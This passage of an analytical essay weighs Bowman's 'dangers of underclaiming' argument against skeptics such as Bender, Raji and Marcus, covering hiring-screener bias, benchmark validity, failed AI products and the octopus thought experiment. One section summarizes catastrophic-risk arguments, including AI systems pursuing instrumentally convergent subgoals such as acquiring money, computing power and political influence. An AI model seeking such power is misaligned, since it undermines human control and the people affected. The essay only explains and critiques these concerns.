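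The manager will not discover the mistake from the company's records, which show how the people it interviewed turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done. The mistake harms the applicants who lose interviews, and they have no say in whether the company keeps the software.

A researcher who insists that no screener can work can't credibly suggest a better one. A researcher who first admitted that the screener was useful could have recommended the other design, which gave far more interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants and still produced nearly three times as many hires per interview as the recruiters did.

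The figures are estimates, because Li and colleagues inferred how applicants the company never interviewed would have fared by looking at similar applicants it did interview. The researchers also defined success mainly by whether the company would have hired someone, so the screener was useful by the company's standards, which may not be the best ones. Both screeners chose more women than the recruiters did, so the standard design was not unfair to every underrepresented group.

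Language models now screen applicants too, and the direction of their bias has changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicants' names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored typically Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were weak enough to be chance, given how many models the study tested.

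So a researcher who warned an employer about bias against Black applicants, citing only the 2023 model, would make the mistake Bowman criticizes. An employer who ran the same test on a newer model would find the warning false, and might dismiss the next one. Most of the newer models still treated otherwise identical applicants differently, however, and a test that changes only the name cannot detect bias that works through someone's school or previous jobs.

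The claim about trust is the weakest step, since Bowman cites no study of how operators react to researchers. A reader of his draft on the Alignment Forum asked whether there was any empirical basis for judging such things, or any similar case to compare. Bowman called this a missed opportunity. He thought other applied fields had probably faced similar situations, but he was "not aware of any good analogies". He suspected that the history and sociology of science were worth a closer look.

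Bowman's reasoning is plausible when a researcher speaks to an operator directly, as Potts does when he answers e-mails from strangers. It is less convincing for most published underclaiming, because a hiring manager is unlikely to read NLP papers. A manager who is saving money may also ignore an accurate warning, even from someone he trusts completely.

Operators may also have reasons to listen that don't depend on their opinion of NLP researchers. A company facing a lawsuit, for example, has to take evidence of bias seriously. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

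Even so, the false claim is no more useful than the true one. Bowman told Potts that using one of the field's datasets to build a résumé screener would be "an enormous red flag", and that researchers could quite easily produce rigorous evidence of how the screener would go wrong without saying that language models can't do anything.

### Preparing for better systems

Bowman lists longer-term effects that depend on systems working very well. They include benefits, such as excellent education, medical advice and legal services for people anywhere in the world, and harms, such as sudden mass unemployment, mass surveillance and misinformation. He thinks technical and policy work on these effects has to begin long before they arrive. Researchers who believe that systems barely work have little reason to begin that work, and they will find it hard to persuade governments and companies to act while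 denying that the field has made progress.

Bowman cites research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training, to support the premise that systems will keep improving. He admits that this research was young and had mostly predicted how well a model guesses text, which is hard to translate into abilities that matter to people. The research gave him a reason to expect better models but didn't show what they would be able to do.

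The forum reader who had asked about comparable cases also asked what would happen if the effects grew instead because companies deployed systems widely, even where it was a bad idea. Bowman replied that researchers in NLP and neighboring fields were already discussing this and that he had little to add. This leaves a gap in his argument, because if most of the harm comes from the wide use of poor systems, as many skeptics expect, people need to hear about failures at least as much as about progress.

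### Four kinds of catastrophic risk

Bowman also summarizes the case that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. He cites a survey of experts to suggest that such systems could arrive within a few decades, and sorts the fears about them into four groups.

*Unaccountable organizations.* Highly capable AI would probably be very profitable and would give power to the companies or governments that first built it. If it could also do much of the work of technical staff, those organizations' leaders would depend less on employees and could more easily make unpopular decisions alone. Better persuasion campaigns might also protect them from outside pressure. A few organizations could then shape humanity's future while answering to almost nobody.

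*Alignment and robustness failures.* Even a well-meaning organization could lose control of its system. Developers have to choose the right objective, but human preferences are too complex to write down easily, and many objectives that stand in for them fail in new situations or when a system pursues them very hard. Developers must also make sure that the system learns the objective they chose, because a small flaw in what it learns could be disastrous if the system is capable enough to have large effects on the world.

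Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or political influence, so a sufficiently capable system might seek these things even if its goal were harmless. Such aims are called instrumentally convergent subgoals. The usual example is a machine whose only task is to make paperclips and which ends up turning nearly all the matter on Earth into them. Bowman thinks the example conveys the idea, though he considers it unrealistic to picture a single machine acting alone on so trivial a goal. He adds that the concern also applies to systems that only exchange text with people.

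Developers cannot directly read a neural network to find out what it has learned, so they may not notice that a model is unsafe or be able to predict how it will behave in new situations. People will still want to deploy the model as soon as they can afford to, because it will be useful. A safe method must therefore be nearly as cheap and easy as an unsafe one, or people will not use it.

Bowman writes that none of the arguments is "conclusive in its current form", although straightforward attempts to refute them had all failed. This is weak evidence in their favor, because the arguments were mostly about systems that nobody had built, so critics had little to test.

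### Change priorities or correct the record

People with money and influence were already acting on these fears. According to Bowman, one foundation had put more than $200 million into research on catastrophic risks from AI, and the same concerns were a stated motive for much of the work at DeepMind and OpenAI. Since GPT-3, researchers studying these risks had turned increasingly to language models but had little contact with NLP researchers.

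He argues that NLP researchers have a reason to get involved whether or not the fears are justified. If the fears are justified, researchers should put less effort into making models larger and more into evaluating them, controlling them and understanding how they work internally. They should also press for better oversight and regulation of large-scale research. If the fears rest on a misunderstanding, correcting it would free the money spent on addressing them for other uses. More importantly, it would reduce the risk that public alarm or regulation puts an end to a useful technology.

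A researcher can accept this without deciding whether she believes in catastrophic risk. But the two possibilities are less evenly balanced than they look, because Bowman also holds that "even a small risk" of a global catastrophe justifies a dramatic response. On that view, a critic would have to show that the risk is close to zero, not just that the fears are probably mistaken, and that is very hard to do with arguments nobody can yet test.

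Underclaiming would be a poor way to persuade people with these fears. Many of them follow the newest models closely, and the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 drew their attention to language models. If a critic tells them that models cannot do something they have seen GPT-3 do, they will stop listening before the critic reaches any better argument.

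## The skeptics' case that hype is the greater danger

Bowman worries that operators who can see that a system works will stop listening to researchers who deny it. Skeptics worry more about people who believe a system works when it doesn't, such as an official who cancels a student's visa because of a faulty voice test. They can also point out that companies pay to spread inflated claims, which reporters repeat and buyers act on, while a conference paper that undersells BERT gets no such promotion.

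### What the skeptics want

Bender, Gebru and Hanna object both to building ever larger general-purpose models and to how companies describe them. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Gebru lost her job at Google over the parrots paper. Hanna, a sociologist on her team, then resigned and is now director of research at DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call AI a scam that enriches certain people. Bender told the newspaper that companies were selling it to medicine, education, law and the military by promising productivity gains that it did not clearly deliver.

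Better models would probably not persuade the skeptics. When Bender (2026) announced a newsletter article on social media in August, she called the middle ground "untenable" and urged "firm 'AI' resistance".

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, asks a narrower question, whether a product does what its seller claims. She and her co-authors accept that people can weigh a working product's drawbacks against its benefits, but they think a product that doesn't work as claimed has no place on the market. Good evidence that a product works would therefore answer her first objection but leave most of Bender's unanswered.

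Marcus has a different complaint, that training ever larger language models is the wrong way to build reliable AI, and he wants researchers to try other methods. But he takes the dangers of AI seriously. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. The signatories asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

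### The harms in the parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. Some of the harms they listed arise before anyone uses a model. They cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search through many possible designs, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure is unusually high because of the search. The researchers who made that estimate also estimated that training the smaller version of BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

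Bender and colleagues were at least as concerned with who suffers the environmental harm. Rising seas may cover the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building comparable language models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They wrote that most language technology serves people who are already well off.

They also argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Developers then filter the text, which can make the sample less representative. The makers of one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This filtered out pornography, but it must also have removed pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about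 themselves.

A model trained on text that contains stereotypes picks them up and repeats them. Some readers will be insulted, and others may come to share the prejudice. If a company uses the model to sort documents or applications, the bias is harder to notice, because neither the company nor the people it is judging can see where it came from.

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," Emily Bender and her colleagues argue that hype also harms the field itself. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. They doubted that work on beating tests of language understanding was bringing the field closer to machines that understand language, and they thought it was taking time from methods that need less data and could serve more languages. Bowman argues that underclaiming wastes research effort too, but neither side measured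 the waste.

Some of the harms require a model that works fairly well. Two researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues feared that extremists would fill message boards with such text, making potential recruits feel surrounded by people who agreed with them. Someone who thought language models could do almost nothing would have no reason to share this fear. Their paper denies that models understand language, but it assumes they can produce convincing text.

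### Why fluent text invites trust

The argument about trust starts with how people read. Readers work out what a writer believes, wants to get across and assumes they already know. They do this out of habit, even with a stranger who lived centuries ago. Bender and colleagues argued that people read a language model's text the same way, although nobody meant anything by it. Readers supply the meaning themselves and then credit it to the model. This illusion gets stronger as models become more fluent, even if the content becomes no more accurate.

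Bender and colleagues cite a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which the software translated as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. If the translation had been garbled, someone might have asked an Arabic speaker to check it, but it was fluent, so the error wasn't apparent. Bender and colleagues thought such errors would be even harder to notice in longer passages of fluent text.

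Chatbots have since provided similar cases. In The New Republic's *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, the reporter Will Oremus described a law professor who asked ChatGPT for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone. The list included a prominent lawyer and cited a Washington Post story that did not exist. The professor caught the error because he recognized the name, couldn't remember any such scandal and looked for the story. Someone who had never heard of the lawyer would have seen an accusation attributed to a respected newspaper. Bender doubts that links to sources solve the problem. She pointed out in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that a reader who does not click on a link cannot know whether the source supports the answer.

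Companies can strengthen the illusion through design and choice of words. Bender's examples in that interview include chatbots that call themselves "I" and the moving dots that appear before an answer, as if a person were typing. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating", which they say oversell the systems and draw attention away from the people responsible for them. They borrow a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who named the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

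Bender calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines". She told the podcast Technology and Security that she wanted the phrase to sound "a little unpleasant" so that people would be cautious. A rude name is not underclaiming in Bowman's sense, because it doesn't misstate what a system can do.

In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, which gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong. Random guessing would average 25 percent on MMLU, a test with four choices per question, and the best models score far higher. Bender may have meant that a model produces answers without regard to whether they are true, which is a claim about how it works, not how often it is right. But many listeners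 will think she means that models are right only by luck, and an hour with a chatbot would give them reason to doubt that, leading to the loss of trust Bowman warned about.

### A museum of everything

Skeptics also argue that researchers' benchmarks make hype look scientific. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare the best-known benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and its rooms include one for carrots and one for things that can tickle you. At the end, the visiting monster, Grover, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

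From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation compared their systems on shared data with a common scoring method. These benchmarks tested the specific task a system was built for, such as transcribing speech. Raji and colleagues accept such tests, but they object when people treat a high score on benchmarks such as GLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures, as progress toward "language understanding" or "vision" in general.

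Their objection is that these benchmarks lack construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability its name claims. They give several reasons for doubting that GLUE measures general language understanding:

- Its creators chose the tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues. They filtered these largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve, and did not start from a theory of what understanding involves.
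- The tasks cover only part of what a reader does. They do not systematically test negation, for example, or what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.
- They mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. To answer the question about the trophy and the suitcase, a system needs to know about the sizes of things as well as English grammar, and a wrong answer doesn't reveal which it lacked.
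- All the text is in English.

ImageNet has similar gaps. About 45 percent of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1 percent from China. Another study found that ImageNet's makers would have collected very different images of weddings, and even of spices, if they had searched in Hindi.

An average score can also leave out what matters to a user. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but anyone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99 percent.

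Companies advertise with such scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Bowman uses DeBERTa's SuperGLUE results only to conclude that it could solve pronoun puzzles BERT could not. Microsoft's claim holds only if SuperGLUE measures something close to general ability, so the criticism weakens it far more than it weakens Bowman's.

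If a benchmark does not measure language understanding, a low score cannot show that a model lacks it. A skeptic who dismisses DeBERTa's success for this reason can't then cite BERT's failure on the same test as proof that models have no common sense.

Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for specific, realistic tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommend other methods, including error analysis, separate results for different groups of people, and adversarial tests like Niven and Kao's. This is good advice for someone buying a system to do one job. It is harder to follow for a model that people use for thousands of jobs, because nobody can test them all, and their paper offers no way to combine the results. Researchers are still working on this problem, and one recent attempt, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), cites their paper.

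Raji and colleagues' paper is partly a criticism of Bowman's work, because he helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE. He still commented on a draft, and they thank him in the acknowledgments. They also quote his article with Dahl, in which the two admit that no simple test can determine whether a benchmark is valid. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman lists their paper and the parrots paper as reading on how hype leads to bad outcomes, and he accepts that better benchmarks alone probably won't be enough. He also models some of his recommendations on the "Bender Rule", Bender's advice that researchers should always name the language they are studying.

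These exchanges were friendly, but they do not settle the main disagreement. Raji and colleagues do not discuss whether underclaiming costs researchers their credibility.

### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) came out in June 2022, a month after Bowman presented his paper in Dublin. It is the most direct counterweight to his argument, though it was not a reply to him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that policymakers, reporters and scholars usually assume that the systems companies sell and governments use do work, and so debate whether a system is fair or whether criminals could misuse it without asking whether it does anything useful.

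Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly check that a tool satisfies the "four-fifths rule", under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They rarely check whether the tool can predict who will be good at the job. Raji and colleagues also mention exceptions. US guidelines on AI in medical devices heavily emphasize performance, and the draft EU AI Act required performance checks before some products went on sale.

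Critics can make the same assumption. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. For example, critics of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica repeated its sales pitch when they warned that it could use people's psychological profiles to influence their votes. The firm's product turned out to be barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

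To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues started from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a system presented as AI or data-driven had caused the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
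| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | A benefits formula built on corrupt records |
| Failures after deployment | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its developers did not plan for | A Google search about seizures that returned advice on what *not* to do as advice on what to do |
| Communication failures | A seller exaggerates what the system can do or hides its limits | Microsoft's claim that its translations were as accurate as people's |

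The last example is also Bowman's example of hype in the research literature. Raji and colleagues add that Microsoft kept the claim in its press material after other researchers had refuted it.

One engineering failure they cite involves English exams that foreign students in Britain took for their visas. In 2014 the BBC found that some students had paid others to sit the tests for them.

The company that ran the exams, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), then used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It labeled 58 percent of 58,459 tests "invalid" and 39 percent "questionable", and cleared only 3 percent. Britain's Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, and it began canceling the visas of people with invalid tests before consulting an outside expert. Experts later put the error rate between 1 and 30 percent. If that is the share of invalid results that were wrong,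 ETS falsely accused between about 340 and 10,000 people.

In another case, Idaho built a formula in 2011 to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them suddenly lost much of their support, the state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose the formula. Its developers had relied on records so full of errors that they had to throw out two-thirds of them. The officials who reviewed appeals could have caught the mistakes, but they said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

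The officials in Britain and Idaho, unlike Bowman's operator, could not judge the quality of the systems they trusted. Which danger is greater therefore depends partly on whether an operator can tell how well a system works. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes usable code, but an official may never find out that a system's error led to a false accusation, because the harm falls on the accused, who may have no good way to prove the mistake.

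Raji and colleagues also point out that proof of failure is useful in court. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without showing that the seller meant to deceive. Under US discrimination law, an employer whose screening tool disadvantages a protected group has to show that the tool predicts something relevant, so a tool that predicts nothing fails without the court having to decide how much inequality is too much. The law has gaps, though. By 2022, no product liability case over defective software had ended in a verdict against the software's maker.

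This approach works only when the system is useless. The standard screener that Li and colleagues studied was good at predicting whom the company would hire, so a lawyer who called it useless would probably lose. The rejected applicants would need someone to admit that it worked and then prove it was unfair. Raji's approach and Bowman's both require accurate evidence about the particular system.

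Her evidence has limits much like his. She and her colleagues selected cases in which a failure had caused harm, so the cases show that such failures are varied and serious, but not how common they are. Few involve language models. The Idaho formula, for example, is not evidence about what GPT-3 could do, and it is no more excusable if a paper underrates GPT-3.

People who study catastrophic risk have since taken up the concern about failing products. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a section on products that do not work as people expect, and warns that confusion about what a general-purpose model can do leads people to rely on it too much.

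### Is talk of catastrophe a form of hype?

Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent machine "extremely premature". They argue that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. In their view, people with this fear presume that developers can already get a system to pursue any goal they clearly state, and that the only difficulty is choosing the right goal.

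Bowman's summary of the risks also includes the possibility that developers choose a good objective but fail to make the system learn it. Such a system would be skilled at many things but unreliable in what matters most, pursuing that objective, so this is a failure of functionality too. The skeptics' examples of unreliable software therefore don't reduce this worry. But the worry also assumes that systems will become capable enough for such a failure to be catastrophic, and the examples are evidence against that.

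Bender goes further and treats the warnings as advertising. She told El Español in November 2026 that people who predict that AI will kill everyone tell the same story as people who predict that it will solve every problem. Both groups say that AI is inevitable and imminent, and assume that companies have built all-powerful machines or soon will. Reporters then ask only whether the machines will be good or bad, and customers conclude that they should buy this "supertechnology" soon. She calls the story a fantasy. That same week, Duran (2026) introduced an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the talk of apocalypse was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

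Some skeptics also object to the attention given to existential risk. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), which summarizes Bender's comments to *National Geographic*, reports that she is more concerned about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI and described it as part of his "descent into doomerism". But skeptics of language models can disagree about existential risk, since one of Sanders's guests was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute whose open letter Marcus had signed.

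A warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it. A locksmith profits when people fear burglars, so a homeowner shouldn't rely on his word alone. But his motive doesn't show whether he is right, and she can check by looking up how many burglaries there have been in her street. The same applies to critics who have a book to sell.

Not everyone who gives the warning sells AI. Bowman was still a professor when he wrote his paper, though he had some industry funding. Marcus often says that the leading companies' products are worse than advertised, which is unlikely to help sell them.

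Bender's argument therefore rests on her claim that the powerful machines are a fantasy. The sales motive behind the warnings does not make them false, but they are false if she is right about the machines. Judging her claim requires an accurate account of what the systems can do.

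## Does a lack of understanding limit what models can do?

Bender has a theoretical reason for doubting that the powerful machines exist. In 2020 she and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much it processes. People who repeat the argument often suggest that such a system must therefore do badly at language tasks. Bowman accepts the argument but thinks this conclusion doesn't follow.

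### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Bender and Koller objected to how casually researchers used words like "understanding". BERT's developers, for instance, had described one of its training tasks as a way to produce "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender later taught the paper to a class, and her University of Washington slides, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, include the paper's definitions.

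*Form* is whatever carries language physically, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of all expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, then meaning M is a set of pairs that each join an expression to an intent:

M ⊆ E × I

A similar set of pairs links each expression to its standing meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same in every use. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but a guest may say it because she wants the window closed. *Understanding* is working out the intent from the expression and its context. A host who agrees that it's cold but leaves the window open has not understood her.

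Bender and Koller then imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and text each other through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and initially knows no English, but Bender and Koller make it extremely intelligent so that nobody can blame its failure on stupidity. It listens for a long time and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it gets lonely, disconnects B and answers A itself.

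O handles small talk well. When A reports that she has built a coconut catapult and starts explaining how, O replies "Cool idea! Great job!", as B might. A is pleased, but only she understands the reply, because O doesn't know what a coconut is. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. B could picture the scene and suggest something, but O has never encountered bears, sticks or anything else except messages, so it can't work out what would help.

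The reasoning behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. O, like a language model in training, receives only the expressions.
3. To learn which intent goes with an expression, a learner has to guess and then check the guess against the world.
4. O cannot check anything against the world, so it cannot learn meaning, no matter how clever it is or how long it listens.

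Bender and Koller support the third step with research on children, who do not pick up a language from television or radio alone. Children learn words faster when they and an adult pay attention to the same thing and both know it.

Bender and Koller also describe a version without animals. Suppose someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model sees the text of the programs but never what happens when a computer runs them. It is then given a program and asked for the output. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, because the training data leaves out what the code tells the machine to do, which is what a program means.

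A year later, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors built on this argument when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They meant a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words it has seen, using probabilities of how words combine, but "without any reference to meaning". Anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning has to agree that a model trained only on text works without reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" is a separate claim about how such a model works, and the octopus thought experiment doesn't support it, because O studies its messages very carefully.

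### A translator without meaning

Bowman calls the proof "straightforward and convincing" under some common definitions of meaning, though not all. If meaning is a relation between language and an outside reality, a system that interacts with the world only through language has no access to meaning.

Bowman then points out that this implies little about what the system can do. Suppose a translation program has built a rich and orderly model of the world entirely from text, and uses it whenever it interprets a sentence. By Bender and Koller's definition, the program still translates without meaning, because everything in its model came from language. Yet it might be the best translator anyone has ever used. On its own, the argument doesn't predict how well a system will do tasks that take place wholly in text.

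A researcher may be right that software cannot understand a résumé, in Bender and Koller's sense, without having shown anything about how well the software picks candidates.

Bowman adds that the argument does not justify strong predictions about models trained on more than text, such as models that learn from pictures as well as words, and models fine-tuned to give labels instead of text. The second group includes most of the systems that competed on GLUE.

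Bowman names six papers that blurred these limits and quotes two of them. Utama and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had studied the success of large fine-tuned models and found them "simply better in leveraging biased patterns". They cited Bender and Koller's octopus paper, which reported no experiments on those models. They could have cited Niven and Kao, or McCoy and colleagues, whose experiments supported the claim. In her University of Washington slides, Bender credits those two groups with showing how BERT used shortcuts, and describes her own contribution with Koller as a "theoretical perspective".

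Jang and Lukasiewicz made a different mistake in 2021. They correctly reported Bender and Koller's claim that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, but they used it to justify a new regularization technique, a change to training that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. A model trained this way still sees only form, so if Bender and Koller are right, the technique cannot help it learn meaning. Bowman worries that readers will think Bender and Koller found a defect in recent models that better engineering could repair.

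### What Bender and Koller predicted

Bowman blames the people who cited the paper, but the paper also contains predictions about performance. Many of the first arguments about it took place in the conference's online chat, which is no longer on the organizers' server. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long essay on the dispute, preserves some of what people wrote there.

Bender and Koller wrote in the paper that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. In the chat, Monojit Choudhury summarized their claim as being that some test can always distinguish such a system from one that understands meaning. Koller agreed, and added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the system. Bender, however, wrote that the point was really what is missing from the input of O and of modern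 language models, rather than when O could fool A. But she also wrote in her slides that O "did not learn to communicate successfully" because it did not learn meaning.

The prediction about a sensitive test is hard to refute because Bender and Koller never specify the test. If a model passes one, they can say it was not sensitive enough. Michael describes an experiment in which OpenAI asked people to tell real news articles from ones GPT-3 had written. The participants were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bender replied to Michael that people can do far more than write journalistic prose. She was right, and the test was weak because it involved no conversation and no surprises. But she could give the same reply after any other test.

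Michael had seen this problem at a symposium in 2015, when someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She had good reason for caution, since other researchers later found flaws that made the test easier than intended. But a skeptic who gives that answer every time a system passes a test can never find out that she is wrong.

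Bender and Koller were more definite in their appendices, where they tested GPT-2, then the best-known text generator. They gave it prompts based on the bear attack. In the version on Bender's slides, A says she is being chased and has only a stick, and GPT-2 produced the replies "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and each completion gave a wrong answer or none. Bender and Koller concluded that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

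That last claim was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which could do arithmetic with three-digit numbers. Like GPT-2, it had been trained only to predict text. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 and that it got the sums right. It also gave reasonable advice about the bear, although Branwen had to word his prompt carefully. By 2023, a student in Bender's class was asking how the argument should change now that GPT-4 "definitely outputs more appropriate responses" to the bear prompt.

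GPT-3's sums are better evidence against Bender and Koller than GPT-4's advice. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on pictures and on people's ratings of its answers, so GPT-4 was not a pure language model and could have given good advice without contradicting them.

Michael thinks the bear advice proves little in either case. The bear example was meant to test how B handles something new by imagining what might happen next and what A needs, but GPT-3 was probably trained on official advice about bears and roughly reproduced it. He also thinks a partner who helps only after careful prompting would be of little use to A, who is running from the bear.

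His defense works less well for the sums. Bender and Koller chose arithmetic because they thought it requires a reader to connect language to an outside world, in this case that of numbers. If they were right, GPT-3 had learned to make that connection from text alone, and their main thesis fails for numbers. If a system can do sums without the connection, then failing at sums was never a sign that meaning was missing.

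They could answer that arithmetic is a special case. Text often contains a sum next to its answer, so a model can see both sides of the relation, whereas the word "bear" refers to an animal that is not in the text. This is a fair answer, but in giving it they would concede that how much a model can learn from text depends on the subject. One would then have to examine each ability separately, because a general argument about form and meaning could not settle in advance what models can do.

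None of this refutes the central claim about meaning. But the claim about sums was precise and wrong, and the authors gave readers some reason to think the paper was about performance. Bowman could have used the appendix as another example of underclaiming, since GPT-3 was more than a year old when he posted his first draft.

### What patterns can teach

Michael also objects that Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on something it wasn't trained to do. O learns to imitate B and is then tested on imitating B, but GPT-2 learned to continue text from the web and was then tested on giving good advice. Its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", is a likely next line in a thriller, even though it wouldn't help someone being chased by a bear.

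He gives another example from a study of BERT by Allyson Ettinger. BERT's top choice to complete "A robin is a ___" was "bird". For "A robin is not a ___", its top choices were "robin" and "bird". BERT seems not to have accounted for the word "not". But people rarely write down obvious truths, and are more likely to mention that pigs fly than that pigs walk. A model that has learned this pattern may predict false sentences even when it has the information to tell them from true ones.

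So a model may give a bad answer because the prompt was poor. But people could excuse any failure this way, as Michael recognizes when he warns both sides against explaining away evidence they dislike. An operator also has to judge a model by the answers it actually gives.

His larger objection is that even if meaning is not in the data, it doesn't follow that nobody can learn it from the data. Statisticians often infer things they never observe. Suppose a prisoner never sees the weather, only whether a guard arrives each morning with an umbrella. After a year he may work out that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and which kind is likely tomorrow. If someone then tells him that umbrellas mean rain, he immediately knows a great deal about the year's weather, nearly all of it learned from watching for umbrellas.

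Michael applies this to O and colors. Suppose O has learned from messages where to place every color word on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed-out, without knowing what any of those words refers to. It then climbs out of the sea and asks A to show it a light color, a dark one, and so on. After a few demonstrations, it can pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it that color. Michael finds it hard to deny that O had partly learned the word before it left the sea.

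Bender accepted part of this in the chat. She wrote that language has a lot of structure, so a learner who gets "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with that structure and get "a long ways". She didn't say how far, or that any existing system could do it. But the dispute is now about how big a toehold a learner needs, and Michael suspects a small one might be enough.

Java code may itself contain evidence of what it means. Programmers write unit tests, short checks that a piece of code gives the right result. A line beginning `assertEquals(f(x),` continues with the value that the function f should return for x, so to predict the rest of the line, a model has to predict what the code does. Bender and Koller had already answered this objection, arguing that a developer would need to equip the learner to recognize and interpret unit tests, which would amount to giving it some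 grounding. Michael replies that these lines are easy to spot, and that training a model to predict every next word rewards it for working them out without help.

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith studied the same idea mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They asked whether a learner could imitate the meanings of a language if it saw only assertions, which they define as statements that two expressions have the same value. To succeed, the learner would have to represent any two expressions as equivalent exactly when they are, but it would not need to know what either refers to.

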